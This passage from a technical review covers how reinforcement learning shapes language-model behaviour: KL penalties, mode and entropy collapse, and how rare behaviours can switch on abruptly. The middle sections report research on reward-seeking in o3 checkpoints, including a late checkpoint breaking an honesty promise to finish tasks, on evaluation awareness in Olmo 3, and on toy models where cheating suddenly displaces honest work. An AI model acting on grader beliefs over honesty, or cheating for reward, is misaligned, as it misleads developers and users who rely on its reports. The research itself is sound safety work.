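The guarantee is strong for a noisy, short-sighted agent but almost useless for a patient, nearly greedy one. The last column shows that better mathematics wouldn't fix this, because the agent's behavior can change sharply. At temperature 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, changing rewards by a thousandth can raise how often an agent chooses a road from 27% to 73%.

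*Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) contains a similar proof for games with so many players that each responds only to the crowd as a whole. In both proofs, the temperature matters only in the last step, when the softmax turns values into choices. In the many-player proof, the limit on how fast values change with the crowd is the same at every temperature.

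Developers often train language models without any discounting, which would make Xu's limit infinite, but the effect on values stays bounded because the tasks end. If the agent gets a single reward at the end, changing that reward by 0.001 changes values by at most 0.001, however long the task is. In endless tasks without discounting, even values can jump. For example, an agent that earns 1 for leaving a room will eventually earn it if it has any positive probability of leaving at each step, but earns nothing if that probability is zero. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves that these jumps occur only at the edge of the set of policies, where some action has zero probability, so keeping some probability on every action avoids them.

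### Penalties for moving away from a starting model

Rewarding a language model for randomness alone would encourage it to produce gibberish, so developers more often use a *KL penalty*. This lowers the model's reward as it moves away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of (trained model's probability / reference policy's probability). The penalty is this divergence multiplied by a coefficient, β, which sets its strength.

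The best policy under this penalty follows in two steps. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty into an entropy bonus and a term that depends on the reference policy. An agent under a KL penalty is in effect an agent with an entropy bonus at temperature β, plus an extra reward of β × log(reference probability) for each output. Putting that extra reward into the softmax formula makes the probability of each output proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). For two competing behaviors, this gives

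odds = reference odds × exp(gap/β)

In log-odds, the reference policy sets where the line starts and β sets how steeply it rises. The table uses β = 0.05 and two different starting points:

| Payoff gap | Behavior starting at one in a million | Behavior starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.005% | 36% |
| 0.4 | 0.3% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 99.6% |
| 0.6 | 14% | 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 55% | 99.99% |
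| 0.8 | 90% | over 99.99% |
| 1.0 | 99.8% | over 99.99% |

The behavior that starts with a probability of one in a million reaches 50% at a gap of 0.69. Its probability rises from 1% to 99% over a range of 0.46, and from 10% to 90% over a range of 0.22. A lower starting probability delays the transition without widening it. Someone checking 1,000 outputs at each gap could expect to see the behavior when the gap reaches 0.35, about half the gap needed to reach 50%.

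These figures describe the end of perfect training, which real training may not reach. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that any other policy scores below the optimal policy by exactly β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. At the gap of 0.69, a model that still almost never shows the behavior scores only 0.035 below one that shows it half the time. It also has to produce about a million outputs to show the behavior once. The behavior could therefore stay rare long after the optimum has moved, then spread quickly once training finds it.

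### A small change to one reward model

Xu also tested the theory by training a large model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, on three kinds of prompts (safety, human values and general), with a separate reward model scoring each kind. A second run was the same except for a slight change to the safety reward model. A third kept the original reward models but left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Both resulting models performed very differently from the first on safety and human-values tests that were unlike the training data.

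The experiment shows that small changes in a training setup can have large effects on the result, but it can't show that the policy jumped. Xu doesn't measure how much the modification changed the rewards, and two points can't distinguish a jump from a steep slope. The KL formula predicts a steep slope for these runs, which used a β of 0.001. Taken at face value, that setting means raising the reward of one kind of answer by 0.005 adds 5 to its log-odds, enough to raise its share of outputs from 8% to 92%. The training method also rescaled rewards within each group of eight answers, which can magnify small differences.

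Chance is another possible explanation. Xu notes that reinforcement learning runs commonly vary because of random sampling, but describes only one run for each condition. Several runs with the same rewards would have shown how much of the difference was due to the modification. A series of progressively smaller modifications would come closer to testing for a jump, because a continuous policy would eventually stop changing, while a policy at a tie would still change. Xu acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic tests of its quantitative predictions.

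### Small advantages over long tasks

So far, the payoff gap has been a single number. In a long task it may be a sum. Van der Laan and colleagues note that an agent with an entropy bonus takes each whole course of action with probability proportional to the exponential of its total discounted reward. (This is exact when actions have predictable results, as in writing text, where each new word simply extends what is already there.)

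Suppose an agent picks one of two methods at the start of a task and has to stick with it. One method earns 0.01 more per step, β is 0.05, and the reference policy has no preference. Each step then adds 0.2 to the log-odds. In a one-step task, the agent picks the better method 55% of the time. With 10 steps, it does so 88% of the time, and with 100 steps, all but twice in a billion. Measured in reward per step, the transition width over *T* steps is

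transition width = 4.39 × β / *T*

Such sums grow easily. In an experiment that Xu reviews, Aggarwal and Welleck trained a model to reason at a requested length by deducting 0.0003 from its reward for each token (a word or piece of a word) above or below the target. An answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3, which would divide its odds by about 400 at a β of 0.05.

This sharpening occurs only if the agent commits to one method for the whole task. If it could choose again at every step, with no step affecting the others, it would pick the better method 55% of the time at each step, however long the task. The reward must also add up over the steps. When a model gets 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the gap in reward between two methods can't exceed 1, no matter how many steps they take.

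The KL penalty can also accumulate. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that it grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning for strategies that depart from the reference policy at a fixed share of steps. Suppose a new method requires a choice at every step that the reference policy makes only 10% of the time. Whatever the task's length, the method needs to earn 0.11 more reward per step to be used half the time. In a one-step task, the agent uses it 45% of the time if its advantage is 0.10 and 55% if its advantage is 0.12. In a 100-step task, the same advantages per step lead the agent to use it about three times in a billion and almost 100% of the time. A longer task can therefore make the new method rarer or more common, but in both cases it narrows the range of advantages over which the agent switches.

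### Why training can still settle on one answer

A KL penalty that acts like a temperature does not necessarily keep a model's answers varied. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, under common settings, a model would put nearly all its probability on one kind of answer, or *mode*, if training under the penalty worked perfectly. With a penalty weight β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, an answer with a reward just 0.1 higher than one that was equally likely before training becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely. An entropy bonus of the same size has the same effect.

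*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* reaches the seemingly opposite conclusion that KL and entropy terms prevent collapse, because the best policy gives every action some probability. Both proofs are correct. But an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice, so ruling out only probabilities of exactly zero doesn't make behavior gradual in any useful sense.

When two answers earn the same reward, the exponential terms cancel and the answers' relative odds remain the same as under the reference policy, at any β. GX-Chen and colleagues tested a case of this by asking a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to choose randomly between 1 and 2 and rewarding both answers equally. They repeated the runs at several values of β, and in all but one, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers. In most runs that answer was 1, which the original model had favored.

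Their formula explains why training didn't even out the original preference, but not why the preference became total, let alone why some runs settled on 2. Something in the training process must have added to the effect. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward a single outcome to maximizing average reward, and a KL penalty counteracts that pressure but does not remove it.

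The strength of the penalty, β, can also be the quantity that varies. GX-Chen and colleagues describe two answers with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, where the reference policy makes the first about 6.7 times as likely. They calculate that the second answer becomes the more likely one when β falls below 0.132, and their simulation confirms it. The change is gradual. Between just these two answers, the probability of the better one rises from 44% at β = 0.15 to 65% at β = 0.10.

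Similarly, *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) describes a critical β below which a model collapses toward whatever earns the most reward. But in its exact solution for bell-shaped clusters of outputs, each cluster's center moves gradually toward the target as β falls. Moving it from 10% to 90% of the way takes an 81-fold drop in β.

Reversing the penalty changes the shape of the transition. The usual version averages over the trained model's outputs, while the *forward* version averages over the reference model's. Many researchers expect the forward version to preserve variety, because it punishes a model for dropping things the reference model would produce. GX-Chen and colleagues derive its optimum:

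probability = β × reference probability / (Λ − reward)

where Λ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Applied to the behavior that starts at one in a million, again with β = 0.05, this formula gives a remarkably abrupt start. The behavior rises from one in 10,000 outputs to one in ten as the gap moves from 0.0495 to 0.0556, a step of 0.006. Under the usual penalty, the same rise takes a step of 0.35.

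After that, the forward version is more gradual. The behavior reaches 50% at a gap of 0.1 and only 95% at a gap of 1, because the share left for worse options shrinks only in proportion to β/gap, as *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) also shows. By the 10%-to-90% measure, its transition is twice as wide as the usual penalty's, yet comes with far less warning. This may matter in practice because GX-Chen and colleagues report that GRPO, a popular training method, may apply the forward penalty by accident.

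They also propose a remedy for collapse that raises the rewards of good but unfamiliar answers by just enough to make all answers above a quality threshold equally likely. With this change, many runs of the task with 1 and 2 gave both answers about equally often. On open-ended questions, models trained this way scored at least as well as conventionally trained ones under a separate reward model, and their answers were more varied on most measures.

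The remedy preserves variety but brings back a jump at the reward threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, β is 0.05, and the most familiar good answer has a reward of 0.9. An answer 100 times less familiar would be about 300,000 times less likely than that one if its reward were 0.499, but equally likely if its reward were 0.501. The jump makes no difference with pass/fail rewards, because no answer scores near the threshold.

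### What smoothness costs

Designers can make the policy as smooth as they want by raising the temperature. Doubling it halves the maximum effect of a given reward change on the policy, but also doubles the maximum reward the agent can lose to randomness. In a choice between two actions, a softmax agent loses at most 0.28 times the temperature in average reward per decision, and the loss is greatest when the actions' rewards differ by about 1.3 times the temperature. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) proves a related result for a continuous range of actions, where the effect of the bonus for randomness on the agent's objective shrinks to zero as the temperature does, though slightly more slowly.

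A loss of that size may be acceptable in a single decision, but errors add up over a long task. To get 100 steps in a row right 95% of the time, an agent has to get each one right 99.95% of the time. With two actions to choose from at each step, that requires a temperature below about 13% of the payoff gap. Designers who want agents to finish long tasks therefore have a reason to lower the temperature in the setting where Xu's guarantee is weakest.

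*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that the forward penalty did worse than the usual one in mathematics tests with a small Qwen3 model, probably because it kept entropy higher than was useful. According to *SAGE* (2026), the usual penalty keeps training stable but limits a model to exploring what the reference model already tends to do. Xu adds that a softmax policy can make a language model less decisive, and that it leaves some probability on subtly wrong or invented content whenever the reward model scores it almost as high as the truth.

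Designers can combine a KL penalty with an entropy bonus, and GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for that case. For the behavior that starts at one in a million under a KL penalty of 0.05, adding an entropy bonus of 0.05 makes the transition twice as wide and leaves the point of even odds at a gap of 0.69. But the bonus also flattens the reference policy, so when the gap is zero the behavior occurs once in 1,000 outputs, a thousand times as often as without the bonus.

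The people who train a model don't always control how random its choices are, because whoever runs it can often lower the sampling temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks its most likely next word. If a behavior depends on a single word, training that moves the word's probability from 49% to 51% can, at that setting, take the behavior from never happening to always happening.

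## A tendency to please the grader that grew while o3 was trained

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning save copies of it along the way, called *checkpoints*. Comparing checkpoints shows how a single model's behavior changes during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses them to track the tendency to please the grader in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, used checkpoints from a run that trained o3's capabilities without any safety training.

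The tendency is *reward-seeking*, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs, rewards, regardless of what users or developers want. People often confuse it with reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that notices it could rig a program's tests but refrains because it expects graders to catch it. That model is reward-seeking but behaves as its designers intended, so counting bad outputs would not reveal the tendency.

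### Giving copies of a model opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues tested for this tendency by changing what the model believed about its grader and checking whether its behavior changed to match. They didn't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or think it is being tested. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognized such a prompt as a test and wrote code in the style the user wanted.

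The researchers instead used *synthetic document fine-tuning*. They had a language model write about 4,600 documents, such as style guides, meeting transcripts and training manuals, set in a fictional world where the grader has a certain preference. They then trained a checkpoint further on those documents. The documents described what the grader rewards but not how AI models behave, so the checkpoint had no behavior to imitate.

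An early version, which used documents to change a model's beliefs about one party at a time, failed. The researchers tested it on models they had trained to please a known party. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. Behavior changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the researchers couldn't tell from the size of the change whom the model was trying to please.

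The final version sets two parties against each other. One copy of a checkpoint learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

log-odds gap = log-odds of double quotes in the first copy − log-odds of double quotes in the second

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers repeated this for two other style choices with no right answer: how to build a list, and whether to catch errors or let the program fail. They also replaced users with OpenAI's leadership or with EU law. As OpenAI explains in its account of the study, the invented EU regulation was a control that the model had little reason to think about. The new version identified the right party each time the researchers tried it on models trained to please a known party.

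### Results from the o3 run

Across 14 coding evaluations of the o3 checkpoints, the average log-odds gap in favor of the grader trended upward from early to late training. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law stayed flat or changed comparatively little.

In a further test, the model had explicitly promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the opposite.

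| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, 87% corresponds to log-odds of 1.90 and 9% to −2.31, a gap of 4.2. Changing the belief therefore multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 68, compared with about 2 at the early checkpoint. With around 300 samples per condition, sampling error is roughly ±0.5 on the late gap and ±0.35 on the early one, so chance can't explain why the gap grew.

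The late checkpoint broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it saw any documents. Believing that the grader rewards completion barely changed its behavior, while believing that the grader rewards honesty made it mostly honest. Its honesty seems to have depended on what it thought would earn reward. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model more honest, probably because they mentioned honesty so often.

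A larger log-odds gap could mean that the model gave more weight to the grader's approval or that its effective temperature had fallen. A fall in temperature would also have magnified the gaps between the other parties. Those gaps grew little on the coding evaluations, which favors the first explanation, unless they were so close to zero that magnifying them made no visible difference.

Less direct measures barely changed. On a separate set of tests, the early and late checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Someone monitoring only those figures would have concluded that training barely affected the tendency, but the promise test suggests it grew more than fivefold.

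### What a few checkpoints can reveal about smoothness

The promise test compares two checkpoints, so it can't distinguish a steady rise from a sudden jump. More checkpoints would help, but they still wouldn't show how quickly a change happened between one checkpoint and the next. With four evenly spaced checkpoints, each interval covers a third of the run. A change that took 1% of the run would look the same as one that took 30% if both fell inside the same interval.

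The upward trend on the coding evaluations is some evidence against one big jump, but averaging weakens that evidence. If the model's behavior on each of the 14 evaluations flipped at a different moment, the average would climb in 14 small steps and look smooth. The trend did vary in strength between evaluations. The results suggest that reward-seeking grew over the run, but they are consistent with growth with or without a jump.

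The growth may also be specific to o3. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a project for an AI safety course, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but did not find the effect. One negative result on another model doesn't refute the o3 finding, but it suggests that this kind of training doesn't always increase reward-seeking.

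A related trait did grow in Olmo. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* describes how often the model remarks that it is probably being tested. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled the rate. Over all of training, however, the rate didn't rise steadily, and the trend in one stage didn't predict the trend in the next. The rate was about 1% during pretraining, rose when the model learned from example answers, fell sharply when it learned from preferences between answers, and rose again under reinforcement learning.

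### Why training spreads traits that nobody rewards

The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the same mathematics describes reinforcement learning. Give every output a score *s* for some trait, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the factor by which one training update multiplies the output's probability. The average score after the update is then the average of ω × *s* over the old outputs. Probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the update, so ω averages 1, and

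change in trait = average(ω × *s*) − average(ω) × average(*s*) = covariance of ω and *s*

This is the *Price equation*, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. A trait spreads if the outputs that have it gain probability, whether or not the trait earned the reward. Suppose 20% of outputs flatter the user, and an update multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of all other outputs by 0.95. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (1.2 − 0.95) = 0.04, so the share of outputs that flatter rises to 24%.

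The full equation has a second term, the average of ω × (change in *s*). This term is zero for any trait measured from the output alone, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever checkpoint produced it. It matters when the trait is a pattern inside the network, because training can change how the network represents the same text.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, which they trained to solve multiple-choice arithmetic problems. Each prompt included a hint from another person, and only correct answers earned reward. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. After training, they gave the model new problems with wrong hints, and changed the hint to see whether the answer changed with it. Like the test on o3, this measures how much behavior depends on one piece of information.

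| Hints correct in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

A model that can't yet do the arithmetic gets 25% of four-option problems right by guessing, so following hints helps only if they are right more often than that. Learning the arithmetic works better still, since models trained without hints got 99% of the problems right. The runs that ended up following hints had therefore settled on a worse strategy, probably because it was easier to find. Chance also mattered, since identical conditions could produce a model that followed almost every wrong hint or one that didn't.

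The Price equation accounted for the change in hint-following to within 0.016. Because the equation is true by definition, the close match confirms that the researchers estimated both sides accurately, but it couldn't have refuted a theory of how training works. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that the equation explains a change between two checkpoints and doesn't forecast the next change.

In their other experiment, they trained a larger Qwen model on word problems for 20 updates and tracked 15 internal features, which are patterns of activity that a separate program had picked out. Features initially associated with high reward generally became more active, and those associated with low reward became less active. Nearly all of this change happened in the first three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving afterward. If checkpoints had been saved only every ten updates, the change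 would have looked like a sudden jump.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, aims to explain which training pressures cause such changes. Their framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, describes these pressures quantitatively, so researchers can test claims they have so far mostly argued about in words. The team checked the framework on several models and reinforcement learning setups.

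### How a steady cause can look like a jump

When an output either has a trait or lacks it, each update multiplies the odds of the trait by the average ω of outputs with it divided by the average ω of outputs without it. If that ratio stays the same, the log-odds rise at a constant rate, *s* per unit of time. The trait then takes 9.2/*s* to go from one in a million outputs to 1%, and the same time again to go from 1% to 99%. On a graph of percentages, the trait seems absent for the first half of this time and spreads to nearly all outputs in the second, even though the ratio is constant throughout.

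Under plain *policy gradient*, the simplest way to train a softmax policy on reward, the contrast is far greater. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by an AI safety research group, gives the rule. Each update changes an action's preference score by the action's probability times its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the current average reward. Suppose there are two actions, and the better one has probability *p*. Its advantage is (1 − *p*) × gap, so its score rises at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*) × gap. The other action's score falls equally fast, and therefore

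rate of change in log-odds = 2*p*(1 − *p*) × gap

When *p* is one in a million, this rate is tiny, because the agent almost never tries the better action and so rarely learns that it is better. The table shows how long a behavior that starts at one in a million takes to reach each level:

| Probability reached | Constant rate (in units of 1/*s*) | Plain policy gradient (in units of 1/gap) |
|---|---|---|
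| 1 in 100,000 | 2.3 | 450,002 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6 | 495,005 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 499,507 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 499,959 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 500,013 |
| 99% | 18.4 | 500,067 |

Under policy gradient, the behavior's probability takes half a million units of time to reach 1%, then only 108 more to reach 99%. Someone running 1,000 tests at a time could expect to see the behavior only after 99.9% of that wait. The payoff gap was constant and the policy was a softmax throughout, so neither a tie between actions nor a lack of randomness caused the apparent jump.

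Plotting log-odds instead of percentages solves the problem when the rate is constant, because the graph is then a straight line that one can extend. It helps much less with policy gradient. An observer who managed to measure the initial rate and extrapolated from it would expect the behavior to take about 14 times as long to reach 50% as it does.

Real training probably lies between these cases. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that across eight models and seven training methods, a single direction of change in the model's parameters accounts for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. The model moves along this direction at a nearly constant pace, and extrapolating from early checkpoints preserved more than 96% of the final reasoning performance. That fits the constant-rate picture for abilities a model uses all the time.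 These results don't show that a one-in-a-million behavior is equally predictable, since it would hardly affect the reasoning scores.

Even with GRPO, the training method in Soubki and colleagues' experiments, a rare behavior's growth depends on how often it appears. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers, which could speed up the growth of rare behaviors, but a group of eight answers almost never contains a one-in-a-million behavior.

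Geodesic's rule also favors the likelier of two equally good actions. Both have the same advantage, so the likelier one gets the larger update and pulls further ahead for as long as the agent sometimes does something worse. This may help explain why most runs in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment ended up giving only one of two equally rewarded answers. Because training uses random samples, chance early in training can also determine which of two equally likely actions comes to dominate.

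Geodesic also considers a model that can honestly solve 80% of its tasks but could get full reward on all of them by cheating. If cheating starts rare enough, the model first learns to work honestly, which leaves a payoff gap of 0.2 between cheating and honest work. If the probability of cheating is then one in 10,000, the formula above implies that it takes about 24,800 units of time to reach 1%, and about 540 more to reach 99%. Developers would see a long period of honest work followed by a rapid shift to cheating, without any change in the reward.

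In another version of the model, training can strengthen either good or bad motives, which lead to the same actions on the training tasks. Three simulated runs that started with different mixtures of motives had identical training curves but behaved differently on unfamiliar tasks. Only the run that started with mostly good motives turned out well. A training curve, however smooth, doesn't show which motives are growing, so Højmark and colleagues had to alter beliefs to measure reward-seeking.

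### Gradual runs that end in different places

Developers choose how many kinds of task to train on, and a small difference in that choice could change the policy a run ends with. Alexander Meinke, who worked on both the o3 study and Trait Selection Decomposition, explores this possibility with a toy model in *Physics of RL* (2026).

Meinke's starting point is the *behavioral selection model*. According to this view, training makes a pattern of reasoning more common to the extent that the pattern leads to rewarded behavior, and the outcome also depends on how common the pattern was at the start. In Meinke's toy model, an agent trains in many environments, and in each one it sometimes reasons about the grader and sometimes relies on a local heuristic. Its expected reward is

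reward = *p* × reward-seeking skill + (1 − *p*) × local skill

where *p* is the probability that it reasons about the grader. Both skills improve with practice, in proportion to how often the agent uses them, and each could eventually earn full reward. Reward-seeking spreads while it earns more than the local heuristic. If the agent masters the heuristic first, the advantage disappears and the spread stops.

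The number of environments matters because a habit of thinking about the grader may be useful in all of them, while a trick learned on one coding task may not help with the next. *Physics of RL* defines the *critical diversity* as the smallest number of environments at which the trained agent's reward-seeking exceeds a chosen threshold. The critical diversity is higher when the habit is rarer at the start, and the relationship is nearly linear on a log-log plot.

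A simpler version, which one can solve by hand, shows how sharp the switch can be. Let reward-seeking transfer perfectly between *N* environments and local skills not at all, and hold the reward-seeking skill fixed. The log-odds of reward-seeking then rise at 2*N* × *p*(1 − *p*) × gap. The gap starts at 0.5 and shrinks at a rate of (1 − *p*) × gap, because the agent practices its local skills only when it isn't reward-seeking. If reward-seeking starts at 1%, training ends as follows:

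| Number of environments | Final share of reward-seeking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 2.0% |
| 80 | 4.6% |
| 90 | 8.2% |
| 100 | 28% |
| 105 | 83% |
| 110 | 99.8% |

Going from 1 environment to 50 increases reward-seeking by one percentage point, while going from 90 to 110 increases it by more than 90 points. This abrupt switch comes from a feedback loop. Once reward-seeking is common, the agent stops practicing its local skills, so reward-seeking keeps its advantage and continues to spread. If reward-seeking starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, the switch happens at about 1,000 environments and still spans only about 13.

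Reward-seeking rises gradually within each run. With 110 environments, it takes 1.9 units of time to rise from 1% to 10%, and another 3.7 to reach 90%. After one unit of time it is at 3.1%, compared with 2.2% in the run with 90 environments. A developer watching both runs would see similar curves at that point, although the run with 90 environments is heading for 8% and the other for nearly 100%. Reward-seeking can therefore rise smoothly during training and still change abruptly with the choices developers make between one model and the next.

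The hand-solved version exaggerates how sharp the switch is because it assumes perfect transfer. Meinke also simulated environments that differ in difficulty and similarity, and again found that rarer habits needed more diversity. But the simulations covered only 16 environment counts between 1 and 10,000, each nearly double the last, which is too coarse to show a switch as narrow as the one in the table. Finding a critical diversity doesn't show that the switch is abrupt either, because the term is defined as the point where reward-seeking passes the threshold, however gradually.

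Meinke calls several of the model's assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task the ordinary way doesn't help a reward-seeking agent do it. One reader of the post objected that reward-seeking may still require skills specific to each environment. If so, training might improve those skills rather than add extra reasoning about the grader.

If the model is roughly right, reward-seeking may have grown in o3 but not in Olmo 3 because the two started with different tendencies or trained on different ranges of tasks. *Physics of RL* proposes testing the idea on small models, first using fine-tuning to make reasoning about the grader more common. Researchers would then train copies on different numbers of environments and check whether reward-seeking takes over with fewer environments when it starts out more common.

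## Reasoning models that lose their randomness during training

Reasoning models learn largely through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or code that has to pass tests. The model writes several answers to a problem, the program grades them, and training makes the model more likely to produce the words in the correct ones. The model then tries fewer alternatives and finds fewer new ways to succeed, so the next round concentrates its probability further. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of such training, describes how this loop ends in a confident model that has stopped learning. This is usually called *entropy collapse*. If it is common, the noise that smooths an agent's behavior shrinks as training makes the agent more capable.

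Most researchers measure the collapse by averaging the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. Its entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon came close to zero. A choice between two words has an entropy of 0.25 when the likelier word has a probability of 93%. The entropy of Verma's search agent fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. In that two-word case, the likelier word's probability would rise from 95% to 98.7%. The run didn't crash, and Verma warns that a model in this state can look healthy on a training dashboard.

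### Accuracy rises as entropy falls

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, followed 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using no entropy bonus or KL penalty. Entropy fell toward zero in every run while accuracy rose and then leveled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. One equation described the relation between performance *R* and entropy *H*:

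*R* = −*a* · exp(*H*) + *b*

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the model and the training data, but hardly on the training algorithm. The model's effective number of options is exp(*H*), the number of equally likely words that would give the same entropy. Performance rises linearly as this number falls toward one. At an entropy of 0.25, the model has 1.28 effective options, so its performance can rise by at most another 0.28*a*. At zero entropy, performance reaches its ceiling, *b* − *a*. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

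The relation is smooth, but it doesn't show that a model must give up randomness to improve. Accuracy and entropy each changed steadily in one direction during these runs, and a curve with two adjustable constants can fit many such pairs. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) held entropy near its starting level with an adjustable bonus. Accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising and overtook that of a model whose entropy had collapsed. The correlation between entropy and average accuracy varied between tests, from −0.89 in coding to +0.63 in following instructions. Cui and colleagues say their fitted relation may not be universal.

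Their account of why entropy falls has firmer support. For a softmax policy under plain policy gradient, they derive

change in entropy ≈ −learning rate × covariance(log *p*, *p* × advantage)

where *p* is the probability of each action and the advantage is how much better it does than average. Suppose the better of two actions already has a probability of 80%. An update then lowers entropy by 0.071 × learning rate × payoff gap. If the better action has a probability of only 20%, the same update raises entropy by the same amount. Entropy therefore falls when training confirms what the model already prefers. In Cui and colleagues' measurements the covariance stayed positive throughout training, and it was highest on easy problems, where the model's first instinct was usually right.

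### An abrupt fall in accuracy

Entropy collapse usually makes performance plateau. For *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Qiyuan Huang, Tianshi Xu and Meng Li trained Qwen and Phi models with five common recipes, two of which included a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Under all five, however, accuracy on problems from a 2026 mathematics competition improved for a while and then dropped abruptly.

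Huang, Xu and Li attribute the drop to a loss of *strategies*, which they define by how training acts on answers, without looking at what the answers say. Making one answer likelier also changes the probability of others, because the same parameters produce them all. To a first approximation, the effect of training on answer *j* on the log-probability of answer *i* is proportional to

*K*ᵢⱼ = *U*ᵢ · *U*ⱼ

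where *U*ᵢ lists how the log-probability of answer *i* responds to each parameter. Two answers belong to the same strategy if training on either makes the other likelier and both respond in nearly the same way to training on any other sampled answer. These groups turn out to resemble what people would call methods. When another language model sorted correct answers by solution method, pairs that used the same method were much more strongly linked than pairs that didn't.

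Their main theorem states that training soon puts nearly all of the probability for a given problem on one strategy, and keeps it there with high probability. It assumes that:

- the training and test problems are numerous and come from the same source;
- the policy that generates answers is refreshed after every update;
- accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1 for about 1/η updates, where η is the learning rate;
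- η is far below the limit on how much one update may change a probability, and 1/η is far larger than the answer's length in tokens but far smaller than the cube of that length.

The runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and length limits between 1,024 and 8,192 tokens, which fits the last condition. The proof also treats the strategies' relative advantages as fixed during an early window.

A second theorem gives the minimum number of usable strategies a model needs to reach a given accuracy. For *N* test problems, the minimum is roughly 2 × *N*^accuracy, provided that each strategy was reasonably common before training and that an answer to one problem is rarely the correct answer to another. Huang, Xu and Li argue that training reduces the number of strategies below this minimum, and that accuracy must then drop. Multiple-choice tests violate the second condition, because many problems share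 the answer "B", so the model can concentrate on one strategy without losing accuracy.

The argument has a gap. The proof counts strategies for different problems separately, so a model with one strategy for each of 500 problems has 500 strategies. The minimum number of strategies reaches 500 only when accuracy reaches 89%, and the conventionally trained models scored at most 84% on the 500-problem test. The two proofs also make different assumptions about the size of an update. The second assumes that one update changes an answer's probability by a proportion of about η, while the first requires a change of about η × length², which is a million times as large for a 1,000-token answer. The experiments therefore show that accuracy can drop suddenly more convincingly than the theorems explain why, and neither theorem predicts how fast it should drop.

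### A warning index and the limits of a fixed penalty

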